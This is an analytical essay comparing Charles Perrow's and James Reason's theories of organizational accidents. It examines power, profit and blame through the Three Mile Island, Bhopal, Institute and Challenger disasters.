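# Power, profit and elite interests in accidents: Charles Perrow's critique of management-centered safety accounts

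## Accident theories and the question of power

Charles Perrow was an American sociologist of organizations who taught for many years at Yale University. In his best-known book, *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, studied many of the same disasters, and his account of how organizations produce accidents has shaped safety practice in aviation, medicine and the energy industry. Both men objected to the habit of blaming the pilot, ship's officer or control-room operator nearest to the event, and looked for causes higher up.

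Reason saw accidents mostly as the result of decisions that turned out badly, and he wanted managers to find and correct them. Perrow, particularly in his later work, pointed to people who controlled a dangerous system, gained from running it unsafely and left others to bear the harm. A management-centered account, like Reason's, traces accidents to faults in how an organization is managed and addresses its remedies to the managers. The question is whether such an account misses who controls a risky system and who gains from it. Perrow's own work is an awkward place to start, because his most famous idea concerns accidents that can happen even when nobody gains from running a system unsafely.

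### Three Mile Island, 1979

According to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, Perrow had never thought about industrial accidents before a US government commission asked him to help investigate the 28 March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania.

The reactor there had two circuits of water. Water in the primary circuit, under high pressure, carried heat away from the core and passed it to a secondary circuit, where water boiled and the steam drove a turbine. If the secondary circuit stops, the core has nowhere to send its heat. Piccard (2011), in a review of *Normal Accidents*, sets out four failures, all of which came within the first thirteen seconds:

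1. Two pumps in the secondary circuit stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from a seal and set off a false signal.
2. Emergency pumps started but achieved nothing, because maintenance workers had closed the valves in front of them two days earlier and nobody had reopened them. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have given this away.
3. As heat and pressure built up in the primary circuit, a relief valve opened to let coolant out, as it should have. Then it stuck open.
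4. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had shut. In fact the light showed only that the valve had received the command to shut.

For 140 minutes the primary circuit lost water through the open valve, some 32,000 gallons, or a third of the coolant. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the core. They could read the level in the pressurizer, a tank with a cushion of steam at the top that absorbs shocks in the pipes, and that level was rising. They had learned to fear a full pressurizer, since without the cushion a shock can burst a pipe. Emergency pumps were forcing cold water into the reactor, so the operators cut the flow back, as their training required. The core needed that water, and more than half of the core melted. *Accidents, Normal* (Perrow, 2001) credits a person who arrived fresh about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest.

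Perrow wrote that any of the four failures would have been easy to handle alone, and that three of them had happened before. In his 1984 book, he concluded that "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, reports that Babcock and Wilcox, which built the reactor, blamed the operators outright, and that the President's Commission spread the blame widely but placed most of it on them. Consultants to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission disagreed and pointed to poor equipment design, procedures and training. Perrow objected that the operators had to decide whether to cut back the water before anyone could know that doing so was wrong.

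### System accidents and component failure accidents

Perrow called a system interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways its designers and operators do not foresee, and tightly coupled when it lacks the slack, time or substitutes that would stop a failure in one part from spreading. A system accident, or normal accident, requires both properties. Several failures interact unexpectedly, and the trouble spreads while the people in charge are still working out what is happening.

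A system can be tightly coupled without having many unexpected interactions, and the reverse is also possible. A dam is tightly coupled, but its failure is easy to understand, even if nobody can stop it. A university is full of unexpected interactions but loosely coupled, so someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can take back a bad decision. A nuclear plant has both properties, which is why Perrow called accidents there "normal". "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he wrote in *Normal Accidents*. He meant that such accidents are built into the system, not that they are frequent.

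Component failure accidents are far more common than system accidents. In these, one or more parts fail, the consequences follow in a sequence that designers had anticipated, and somebody could have prevented the accident. Piccard gives Perrow's rough estimates that the American nuclear industry produced about 3,000 event reports a year, that a tenth of these described accidents, and that perhaps 5 to 10 percent of those were system accidents. That comes to between fifteen and thirty system accidents a year, very few of which can have hurt anyone.

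A true system accident can happen without greed. Perrow writes in the encyclopedia article that in the purest case there is no production pressure (pressure to deliver output, savings or speed at the expense of safety), and that no designer, manager or operator has done anything seriously wrong. Production pressure makes small failures more common, which gives them more chances to interact.

Three Mile Island fits this description less well than its fame as the standard example suggests. Perrow's 1981 article mentions a relief valve that had leaked for weeks and a burst disc that nobody had replaced. The light that misled the operators had been installed as a cheap fix after an earlier failure of the same valve. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cut back the emergency water in nearly the same circumstances, and escaped damage because the reactor was running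 at about 9 percent of capacity. Engineers at Babcock and Wilcox wrote a memo urging the company to warn its other customers, but it had still not done so when Three Mile Island failed nineteen months later.

Perrow defended even this. He pointed out that memos of that sort were plentiful, that some of the company's experts honestly feared the memo's advice would cause a different accident, and that the new instructions did prove dangerous at another plant and had to change again. He argued that the memo stood out as the warning only afterward. But by 2001 he conceded that people at all levels of the company running the plant did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) defined a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to be safe. He did not count the Fukushima disaster of 2011 as one, because the plant's owner had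 ignored warnings and trained its workers poorly. By that definition, it is doubtful that Three Mile Island was a normal accident. Perrow could still claim that, with this type of plant, even a company that did try hard would have had such an accident sooner or later. The episode supports that claim because it shows how the interaction works, but it does not clear the company of blame. It also shows that whether an accident counts as normal depends on which warnings we think a reasonable person would have heeded.

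Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that complexity and coupling are dangerous but find Perrow too pessimistic. They argue that the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy, which does make a system more complex because it adds backup devices. Engineers can also remove a hazard, substitute a safer material, or simplify and decouple the design. This criticism is a little unfair to Perrow, who recommended redesign and decoupling himself, but it sharpens the question of power. If a simpler design would have done the basic job, then someone preferred the dangerous one, usually because it was more efficient. Perrow's example is the American power reactor, which scaled up a smaller and safer navy design to save on cost per unit of output, a choice the operators at Three Mile Island in 1979 had not made. Canadian reactors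 were reportedly more forgiving and far less efficient.

### Reason's model

Reason's work included the accidents that Perrow set aside as preventable. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) distinguished two ways people contribute to a disaster. Active failures are errors and violations that have an immediate effect, made by people in direct contact with the system, such as pilots, train drivers and control-room staff. Latent failures, which he later called latent conditions, are weaknesses such as poor design or understaffing, created by decisions made far from the accident. They lie dormant until something triggers them. He compared them to pathogens that a body carries for years before it falls ill.

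Reason's diagram of an accident is a row of planes, one behind the other: senior decision makers, line management, the preconditions of work (reliable equipment, skilled and alert staff), the work itself, and the defenses meant to contain hazards. A mistaken decision at the top becomes a staffing or training problem in the middle and an unsafe act at the front. Usually a defense stops it there, but occasionally weaknesses in all the planes line up and an accident happens. Reason argued that accidents rarely originate at the front line, citing an industry analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984. The analysis found 387 root causes, and by his reckoning operators had initiated only about 8 percent of them.

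Reason wrote that the higher a person stands in an organization, the greater that person's opportunity to create latent conditions, and he cited Perrow for the point that complex and tightly coupled systems will hold more of them. He differed from Perrow's later work in describing what senior executives do as making *fallible decisions*. He thought some such decisions were inevitable even in the best-run organizations, and that the task was to detect and repair their effects. His main explanation for why organizations put production ahead of safety was that the rewards of production are quick and certain, while those of safety are not. He did recognize worse cases, and borrowed the label "pathological" for organizations that habitually sacrifice safety to productivity and evade the rules. But his diagram has no plane for owners and investors, and he did not ask who gets the money that thin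 staffing saves.

In the chapter on safety culture (the shared attitudes and habits of an organization toward danger) in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, Reason (1997) "stands with the managers" when choosing between two ideas of culture. One treats culture as something an organization has and that management can change, and the other treats it as something the organization is. Reason prefers the first, which is the managers' idea, because it allows for action. His choice shows that he was writing for managers, but not that he was taking their side against anyone.

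Dekker and Nyce (2013), in *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, criticize safety science more broadly, including Reason's work. They write that safety researchers recommend that organizations share concern, change norms and learn, but seldom mention who decides any of this. They also cite a later book by Reason for the view that tracing accidents to causes such as the Soviet economy or NASA's budget dilutes accountability. Reason's objection is fair when an explanation ends in "the economy", which gives nobody anything to repair, but it doesn't justify leaving out owners and boards, who are much closer to a plant than the economy is.

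### Where power stood in the 1984 book

Perrow's earlier writing on organizations had focused increasingly on power. In 2012 he recalled that when he turned to Three Mile Island, he quickly decided that "something other than power was at work here", namely complexity and coupling. On its own, that remark could suggest that *Normal Accidents* has no politics in it.

*Normal Accidents* has a good deal to say about power. In the closing passage, Perrow places the trouble in systems rather than in individual motives, errors or even political ideologies, but he adds that these are "systems that elites have constructed, and thus can be changed or abandoned". He also warns against accepting that military superiority and private profits are worth the risks. The page references in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*'s 1985 review of the book show that he raised these concerns before the closing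 passage. He wrote early on that no technological imperative obliges anyone to have nuclear power (p. 11), and he concluded that society should abandon it (p. 304). He also complained that formal risk assessment all too often supports the activities that public and private elites already favor (p. 314).

Perrow also asked who gets hurt. He sorted victims into operators, then other workers and users such as passengers, then bystanders, and finally fetuses and future generations. Each successive group is larger, receives less compensation and knows less about the risk. Counting all deaths alike hides these differences, which Perrow thought was convenient for those who wanted the technology. His reviewer admired the concern for future generations but found the economics vague. The vagueness matters because Perrow's case for abandoning a technology rests partly on how much the alternatives cost.

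### Three claims about power

Perrow's writings contain three different claims about power, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

In his 1984 book, Perrow claims that people with power decide which risky systems exist. They make these choices years before any accident, so the claim can hold for a system accident in which everyone on duty behaves well, and even if the builders sincerely believe the system is safe. Supporting the claim requires showing who made the choice, what alternatives they rejected, and whether the people who would bear the risk had any say.

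Perrow later argued that power explains preventable accidents. In his 1999 afterword to *Normal Accidents*, he reviewed the best-known disasters since the book first appeared and found that none was a system accident. He went on to write about executive failure, in which top executives knowingly take a dangerous course despite warnings. Here his account competes directly with Reason's, since both explain component failure accidents. Thin staffing, for example, can result from an executive underestimating a danger or from one accepting it on other people's behalf. Distinguishing the two requires a record of what the executive knew and who gained, and that evidence is often hard to get.

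**Power determines who takes the blame.** Perrow made this claim from the start of his work on accidents. In 1981 he wrote that owners dislike the category of the normal accident because using it would mean admitting liability and expecting another disaster. In a passage of his 1984 book that Dekker and Nyce quote, he observed that finding a design at fault means expensive shutdowns and refitting, and finding management at fault threatens those in charge, while "finding that operators were responsible preserves the system". Dekker and Nyce are not sure that self-protection is the reason. They suggest that investigators may settle on operators because the link between an act and its result is easier to demonstrate the closer the act is to the accident. Either way, an unfair inquiry is poor evidence of what caused the accident. If Perrow was right about Three Mile Island, the operators there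 were blamed for an accident that greed did not cause.

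## Bhopal, 1984: production pressure, blame and who bears the risk

In December 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, a city in central India, killed thousands of people. The disaster led Perrow to extend his theory to preventable accidents. The plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited. The American chemical company Union Carbide owned 50.9 percent of this subsidiary, and the Indian government held 22 percent.

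### A plant for sale

The plant made Sevin, a pesticide, on a site that the city had zoned for light industry and commerce. According to Broughton (2005), in *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, the plant at first had approval only to blend ingredients, including small amounts of methyl isocyanate (MIC) that the parent company shipped in. The hazard grew when competition pushed the subsidiary to make the ingredients itself, and from 1980 it produced MIC on site.

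MIC is a liquid that boils at 39°C and reacts with water, giving off heat. Its vapor is toxic and heavier than air, so it stays near the ground. MIC is normally stored between –10°C and 0°C, according to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012). *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* notes that large German and Japanese chemical companies would not keep MIC in large tanks. Other manufacturers later made the same pesticide without MIC, at a higher cost.

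By 1984 crop failures and debt had left Indian farmers with little money for pesticides, and the plant was running at a quarter of its capacity. In July its managers received orders to close it and prepare it for sale. When no buyer came forward, the subsidiary planned to dismantle the main units and ship them to another developing country, but the plant kept running in the meantime. Management had cut staff, pay, training and maintenance. The National Research Council also lists high turnover and a poor response to problems found in inspections. Broughton writes that the local government knew of safety problems but hesitated to burden a struggling company that employed so many people.

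### The night of 2 December

At about eleven in the evening, an operator noticed a small leak and rising pressure in a tank that held around forty tons of MIC. According to a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*, the pressure was high but still within the tank's working range. Water, perhaps as much as a ton, had got into the tank and was reacting with the MIC. As the MIC grew hotter, it also began to react with itself, adding more heat and pressure. After midnight, a safety valve opened and the gas escaped.

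Several safeguards should have slowed the reaction or caught the gas. None of them was in working order.

| Safeguard | Purpose | State that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC cold, so that any reaction with water is slow | No coolant: staff had drained it for use elsewhere in the plant |
| Vent gas scrubber | Neutralize escaping gas with caustic soda | Off for three weeks |
| Flare tower | Burn whatever gas passed the scrubber | Out of service, with a corroded pipe |
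| Water curtain | React with gas in the open air | Corroded, and too small for such a release |

*Rethinking Bhopal* reproduces Union Carbide's list of safeguards, which also includes an alarm meant to sound when the tank reached 11°C. Without refrigeration the tank was always warmer than that, and staff had disconnected the alarm.

Workers turned off the plant's public siren soon after it first sounded, following a company procedure meant to avoid alarming neighbors over small leaks. Many residents ran out of their homes into the gas. Hospitals did not know which gas it was or what it did to people.

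Estimates of the death toll vary widely. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lessons Learned Database* lists an official toll of 2,153 and unofficial estimates of more than 16,000. They differ partly because nobody knew how many people lived in the shanty town next to the plant. Broughton gives about 3,800 immediate deaths, as many as 10,000 in the first few days, and a reported 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the following two decades. Perrow used 4,000 to 10,000.

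### The verdict of the 1999 afterword

Perrow's afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* covered Bhopal, the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. In it, he also disagreed with the sociologist Diane Vaughan about Challenger and drew on Scott Sagan's study of American nuclear weapons. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow repeated his conclusion that none of the four was truly a system accident. He held that designers, managers and workers had all made large mistakes, and that each disaster was clearly avoidable.

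Many readers took the same disasters as proof of Perrow's theory. A reviewer of the new edition wrote in Technology Review (2000) that they had borne out his warnings about complexity and tight coupling "perfectly". In *Bhopal*, Ayres and Rohatgi (1987) wrote that the leak put several assumptions in doubt, including the idea that anyone can know enough about a complex chemical process to design a totally safe system.

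The evidence supports Perrow's own reading. The reaction between MIC and water was a known hazard, and the designers included refrigeration, a scrubber and a flare because they foresaw trouble in the tanks. In September 1984, less than three months before the leak, a Union Carbide memo warned of a runaway reaction in the MIC tanks at its American plant. Representative Henry Waxman released the memo after the disaster, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waxman Hits Carbide on Leak Perils*.

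Repairing the safeguards might not have been enough. Praful Bidwai, an engineer and journalist who investigated the disaster for the *Times of India*, called the plant "grossly underdesigned" and concluded that the disaster would have happened even if every device had worked and the staff had maintained the plant properly (quoted in Multinational Monitor, 1987). That may go too far, since a cold tank would have given the operators more time. But if Bidwai was even partly right, better managers in Bhopal could not have fixed every problem, because the parent company had designed the plant and had to approve its major equipment.

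### Why preventable accidents continue

*Accidents, Normal* gives three reasons why accidents that people could prevent still happen in dangerous systems.

Perrow begins with production pressures, which he thought were growing with global competition, privatization and deregulation. His example is the petrochemical industry, where companies gave the riskiest maintenance work to contractors whose non-union employees were inexperienced, poorly trained and poorly paid. Deaths among those workers did not appear in the industry's own safety statistics, so the plants looked safer than they were.

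He also blames investigations by people with a stake in the result. He had argued since Three Mile Island that they tend to fault the operators rather than the system. He objects to their method as well. When investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they name A and B as the cause, but nobody visits the plants that had both conditions and no accident. The investigators may therefore miss a condition C that made the difference.

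Perrow's last reason is the socialization of risk, in which those who profit pass the cost of accidents on to the public. He describes a large reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers, which collected premiums in many currencies and found that it earned more by trading the currencies than by insuring property well. It hired more traders and cut its property inspectors, leaving those who remained too little time to rate risks properly. It also encouraged them to sign up dangerous properties, which brought in more premiums to trade with. Losses rose, but the trading gains more than covered them, and the public bore the cost of the additional fires and explosions. Insurers had once pressed their customers to be safe because claims cost them money, but this company no longer had that incentive. Perrow neither names the company nor gives a source.

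### Why there has been only one Bhopal

Perrow pointed out that hundreds of chemical plants had had the potential for a disaster like Bhopal for decades, but only one such disaster had happened. He concluded that it is hard to have a catastrophe. It takes a large amount of toxic or explosive material, the right wind or a spark, people living close by in flimsy houses, no warning, and a poor emergency response. If any one of these is missing, the accident may kill few people or none. The chemical works at Flixborough in England exploded on a Saturday in 1974, so few workers were on site and most of the townspeople were away shopping.

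According to Perrow, the US government calculated after Bhopal that the country had seen 17 releases with the same catastrophic potential in 20 years, but the other conditions for a catastrophe had been missing each time. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported similar evidence from American plants' own leak records. One leak released 40 tons of ammonia, as much gas as escaped at Bhopal, though ammonia is much less poisonous than MIC. Nearly every record cited a small oversight such as a corroded pipe, a weak gasket or a broken gauge.

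Perrow concluded from this in *Accidents, Normal* that killing hundreds or thousands of people at once is so difficult that elites may feel free to keep building risky systems. The owners of a plant can run it badly for decades without facing consequences.

This reasoning has two weaknesses. First, long runs without disaster can also mislead an honest manager into believing that the plant is safe. That would be one of Reason's fallible decisions, and the count of 17 releases does not show whether managers made this mistake or were cynical. Second, some of the missing conditions depended on people's choices. Perrow contrasts the Vaiont dam in Italy, where 3,000 people died without warning, with a dam failure in the United States that killed only a few because people had several hours' notice. People decide whether to give a warning and how close to a plant others may live. At Bhopal, both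 the siting and the silenced siren were within human control.

### Institute, West Virginia

Union Carbide also made MIC at Institute, West Virginia, in a plant that had served as the model for Bhopal. Inspectors from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) went there in the weeks after the disaster. They reported that the plant met federal standards and that the odds of a similar disaster in the United States were "extremely remote" (*Firms Linked to Methyl Isocyanate Fined*, Los Angeles Times), but the plant later had its own toxic leak.

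Perrow dated the leak differently in different accounts. *Accidents, Normal* places it eighteen months after Bhopal, while Perrow (2011), in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, places it nine months after OSHA's clean bill of health. Coppock, in *Communicating Corporate Disaster*, dates it to Sunday, 11 August 1985, just over eight months after Bhopal. In Perrow's telling, OSHA returned after the leak, found "an accident waiting to happen" and imposed a trivial fine. He called this his favorite example of regulatory incompetence, a case of inspectors seeing what they were predisposed to see.

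The details make the reversal less stark. OSHA's first inspection was of the unit that made MIC, where Union Carbide had since spent about five million dollars on safety. The leak came from another unit, which made the pesticide aldicarb. A faulty flow meter had let too much aldicarb oxime, an ingredient, into a reactor, and engineers pumped the mixture into a second reactor that had stood unused since the previous year. Steam surrounds a reactor of that type to control its temperature, and a company spokesman conceded to the Los Angeles Times (1985) that the chemical would probably never have met steam in a regular storage tank. The mixture broke down and expelled about 3,800 pounds of material, none of it MIC. The shift supervisor's computer model predicted that the cloud would stay inside the plant, but it drifted over a residential area and a shopping center. The college next to the plant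 was empty because it was a Sunday. Hospitals treated 134 people and admitted 28.

Afterward, OSHA conducted a wall-to-wall inspection. In *Statement by the U.S. Department of Labor Secretary William E. Brock*, Brock (1986) announced 221 alleged violations in the first five of the plant's eighteen units, with proposed penalties of $1,377,700, the largest in the agency's history. He spoke of "complacency" and "a willful disregard for health and safety". Workers without respirators had to sniff the air to locate leaks of phosgene, a deadly gas used to make MIC. Yet only $10,000 of the proposed penalties concerned the sniffing, while about $1.29 million, or 94 percent, was for failures to record injuries and illnesses.

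The penalties also shrank. The case record in *Union Carbide Corp Agricultural Products Co* lists a final figure of $242,610. For the leak itself, OSHA settled for $4,400 and the purchase of a $25,000 training simulator, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986).

The inspectors had looked at different things, so Institute is weaker evidence that they reversed themselves than Perrow suggests. It better supports his argument about who bears the risk. Coppock notes that most residents of Institute were Black, and that the company had not hired Black workers until a few years earlier. Most of the people nearest the plant had therefore lived with its danger without being able to work there. Perrow writes that the company promised to keep only small amounts of MIC on site but soon resumed storing it in bulk. In 2008, when Bayer owned the plant, an explosion killed two workers and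 threatened to release 4,000 gallons of MIC.

### Sabotage or neglect

Union Carbide's investigators reported in March 1985 that between 120 and 240 gallons of water had entered the tank "inadvertently or deliberately", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Water in Tank Blamed for Bhopal Toxic Gas Disaster*. The company later blamed sabotage, first by a previously unknown group of Sikh extremists and then by a disgruntled employee. Two decades later, it still described the cause as deliberate sabotage on its website. Broughton calls these scenarios fabrications and says many independent sources disputed them.

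The usual alternative explanation is that the water came from a routine job. Workers were flushing out pipes that evening, and a faulty valve may have let water into the tank. Kok, Choong and colleagues (2019), in *Bhopal gas tragedy*, write that nobody will ever know exactly how the water got there, and IChemE's database also leaves the question open.

A better reply to the company is that sabotage, even if it happened, could explain the water but not the idle refrigeration unit, scrubber and flare. The sabotage account also drew attention away from the design and the cost cutting, where the company was most open to blame. That is a reason to examine the account closely, but it does not prove it false.

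Union Carbide also said that its Indian subsidiary alone had built and run the plant. But Multinational Monitor reported that the parent company had designed the plant and had representatives on the subsidiary's board. The Indian government was also an interested party. It owned part of the subsidiary and was responsible for regulating it, and a March 1985 law made it the victims' sole legal representative.

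### Testing the three reasons

Bhopal gives the most support to production pressure, although the pressure was to save money on a business the company wanted to be rid of, not to raise output. The cuts in staff and maintenance came before the leak, and the missing coolant let the tank heat faster, so the savings could plausibly have led to deaths. But Perrow's own objection about conditions A and B applies here. Many struggling plants cut costs and never have a disaster like Bhopal, so cost cutting alone cannot explain it.

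It also does not settle the dispute with Reason. His model describes the plant well: decisions made far from the tank created latent conditions, which lay dormant until water got in. The National Research Council takes a similar view and calls serious flaws in the facility's management a root cause. To go further, Perrow needs evidence that people higher up knew of the danger and accepted it for others. There is a little evidence of this, since the company did not pass the 1984 warning about the Institute tanks on to Bhopal. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Carbide Denies W. Virginia Plant Is a Threat* that the company said it had "no reason" to, because the main flaw was in a cooling system that Bhopal did not use. But the warning does not show who decided to leave Bhopal's safeguards idle, or whether that person understood the possible consequences.

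Bhopal only illustrates the role of investigations by interested parties. The sabotage account came after the leak, so it cannot have helped cause it. An investigation could have contributed only if an earlier inquiry at the plant had blamed workers to avoid expensive repairs. The aftermath does support Perrow's separate claim that power determines who takes the blame.

The socialization of risk raises the same problem of timing. Others undoubtedly bore losses. Union Carbide settled for $470 million, and its shares rose 7 percent on the news. By October 2003, families of the dead had received an average of $2,200. Broughton cites a calculation that compensation at the rate American courts awarded to asbestos victims would have exceeded the $10 billion that the company was worth and insured for in 1984. But nobody has shown that managers let the safeguards lapse because they expected the company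 to pay so little. The company also suffered, shrinking to a sixth of its former size, although its shareholders and top executives did well out of the restructuring.

Bhopal gives stronger support to Perrow's oldest claim, that people with power decide which risky systems exist. Union Carbide chose a process that used MIC and designed a plant that stored it in large tanks, while other companies avoided one or the other. The people in the shanty town had no part in accepting the risk. Better management of the tanks would not have changed Union Carbide's choice. The safety programs that the industry adopted after Bhopal don't address such choices either. According to the National Research Council, managing risk through them "generally assumes that the chemical hazard risk already exists and is accepted".

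## Challenger, 1986: organizational culture or power?

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger left a much better record than Bhopal, where nobody could show what senior people knew when the safeguards lapsed. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets had advised NASA, the American space agency, against launching in the cold, and the company's managers had overruled them. A presidential commission questioned the participants and collected their documents. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied that record for almost ten years and concluded that the managers had made a mistake while following the rules. Perrow knew her evidence but thought she had explained away an exercise of power.

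### A joint that opened

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments to keep the hot gas in. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident began its history of the joint in 1973, when NASA gave the booster contract to Thiokol, later Morton Thiokol. NASA's evaluators had rated Thiokol last of four bidders on design and first on management. Thiokol's bid was the cheapest, and the officials who chose it decided its technical faults would be easy to correct.

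In a 1977 test, Thiokol found that pressure inside the booster bent the two sides of a joint apart, although the designers had expected it to press them together. This loosened the O-rings in the milliseconds after ignition, just when they had to seal. Thiokol did not think the problem was significant, but engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, disagreed, and one recommended a redesign.

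The shuttle flew with the joint anyway, and on its second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned part of a primary O-ring. A year later Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup, and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. In January 1985, on the coldest launch until then, soot got past the primary rings in both boosters. That summer, after the second ring in another joint was damaged, Marshall put a formal "launch constraint" on further flights. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project there, waived the constraint six times in a row before Challenger's last flight.

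### The night of 27 January

Forecasters expected about 26°F (–3°C) at the planned launch time. Thiokol's engineers in Utah asked for a teleconference with Marshall and with the NASA managers at the launch site in Florida. The Presidential Commission reconstructed the call from testimony. The engineer Roger Boisjoly argued that cold would harden the rubber O-rings and slow the seal, and compared the effect to pushing a brick instead of a sponge into a crack. When someone asked him for numbers, he had only the flight record, which was mixed because a launch at 75°F had also let soot through. He answered that the coldest earlier launch had let through much more. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the O-ring temperature on that flight.

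Mulloy rejected the reasoning, objecting that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. He later accepted that he might have asked whether the company wanted him to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went over their case again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading the managers. Jerry Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive there, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without polling the engineers. At about eleven they rejoined the call and recommended launching, and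 Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing.

The NASA officials with the final say over the launch never heard about the dispute. Marshall's deputy shuttle manager had advised telling them, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to. About fifteen minutes after the teleconference, Mulloy spoke by telephone to one of those officials about bad weather at sea but did not mention the dispute. He told the Commission that the O-ring question belonged at his level and had been resolved there. The temperature was 36°F (2°C) when Challenger lifted off the next morning, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

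The Commission called the decision flawed and concluded that Thiokol had reversed itself to accommodate a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's own history of the Marshall center, the Commission blamed the accident mainly on poor communication and management at Marshall, and that interpretation has dominated discussion since.

### How Vaughan changed her mind

Vaughan began with much the same view. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she recalls that she was comparing cases of misconduct and wanted an example from an organization that did not seek profit. She theorized that competition and scarcity push organizations to break rules. Thirteen months in, she checked the three most controversial of NASA's supposed violations against its written procedures and found that the people involved had followed them.

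Commission members, for example, took "waive" to mean that Mulloy had ignored the launch constraint. At NASA, a constraint required an extra review before each flight, and a waiver was the signed document that recorded the review and allowed an exception. Another example is the phrase "acceptable risk", which shocked the physicist Richard Feynman, a Commission member, when he saw it on charts for the boosters. Vaughan found it on charts for other parts of the shuttle too. A NASA document from before the first flight explained that some risk would remain in every part and that engineers had to state whether they accepted it.

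Vaughan called the longer process the normalization of deviance. After a flight, engineers would find damage that the design did not allow for and treat it as a possible danger. They would analyze it, decide how much damage the joint could stand, and judge the risk acceptable. When the next flight returned safely, that judgment became a precedent, and engineers measured the next, slightly worse damage against it. Because each step was small, nobody had to decide to fly with a joint as bad as the one on Challenger.

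Vaughan argues that this went on for years because of a "culture of production", in which engineers and managers alike saw compromises between cost, schedule and safety as a normal part of the job. She also points to "structural secrecy", meaning that the organization's layers obscured how serious the problem was. At the lowest level of review, engineers argued for days over thick packets of charts, but the top-level review covered the boosters in two pages and ten minutes.

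Her best evidence against the view of managers as amoral calculators is that the engineers who opposed the launch had written the earlier assessments that called the joint safe to fly. Of the fifteen working engineers in the teleconference, the Commission called only the seven who opposed the launch to testify. NASA also did not always put the schedule first. It had already delayed this Challenger mission three times, and the same booster engineers had once held up a launch for two months. Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, adds her argument from self-interest that a calculating manager would hardly have risked a disaster that was bound to ruin the program.

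Some of Vaughan's corrections hold up better than others. She criticizes the Commission for reporting that Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, had called the joint's design unacceptable in 1977, when he had written that making *no change* to it was unacceptable. But the Commission quotes Ray correctly in its history of the joint, and adds that he drafted a 1979 memo, signed by a colleague, that called Thiokol's defense of the design "completely unacceptable". Vaughan is more convincing when she notes that Ray later joined the team that carried out some of his fixes, and had come to accept the risk before 1986.

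Meiksins finds her argument mostly persuasive but objects that people can use rules as cover, so following the rules does not show that they acted in good faith.

### Perrow's objection

Perrow discussed Vaughan's book in the 1999 afterword to *Normal Accidents*. He thought that her account played down the corruption of NASA's safety culture and left out the case's "extraordinary display of power". Engineers who later left Thiokol had said that managers overruled them the night before the launch. "We miss a great deal when we substitute culture for power," he wrote. He complained more broadly that safety researchers treat accidents as a matter of technique and management, and rarely ask how much efficiency should count in a risky system or who can impose it.

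Perrow criticized the engineers for failing to arrange their data in a way that made the effect of temperature hard to dispute. But he also dramatized the scene. In his account, the engineers pounded tables and managers told them to put on managerial hats. According to the testimony, Mason made the remark about hats only to Lund, who was already a vice president, and both men remembered the managers' last discussion as calm. Boisjoly said he would never deny managers the right to hear an engineer out and then decide.

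The engineers had no vote, and Mason took the decision away from them, so Perrow's argument does not depend on the pounded tables. The balance of power between NASA and Thiokol was less simple. If Hardy meant what he said, Thiokol could have stopped the launch by sticking to its recommendation, so NASA did not overrule anyone. But NASA was Thiokol's customer. The contract was worth an estimated $800 million and was cost-plus-award-fee, meaning that NASA covered Thiokol's costs and added a fee that depended on how it rated the work. Thiokol therefore had a good deal to lose by annoying Marshall. The managers' testimony about the caucus, however, concerns temperature and damage to the rings, not the contract. Mason said that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him, while Lund said that they had made him wonder what he had missed.

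Lund also told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He had no proof that the seal would fail, so he gave way. This looks like power, because a customer can shift the burden of proof without giving an order, and a contractor can hardly do the same to a customer. But Lund said that he noticed the reversal only days later, and Vaughan uses "culture" to mean just this kind of acting on assumptions that people don't see.

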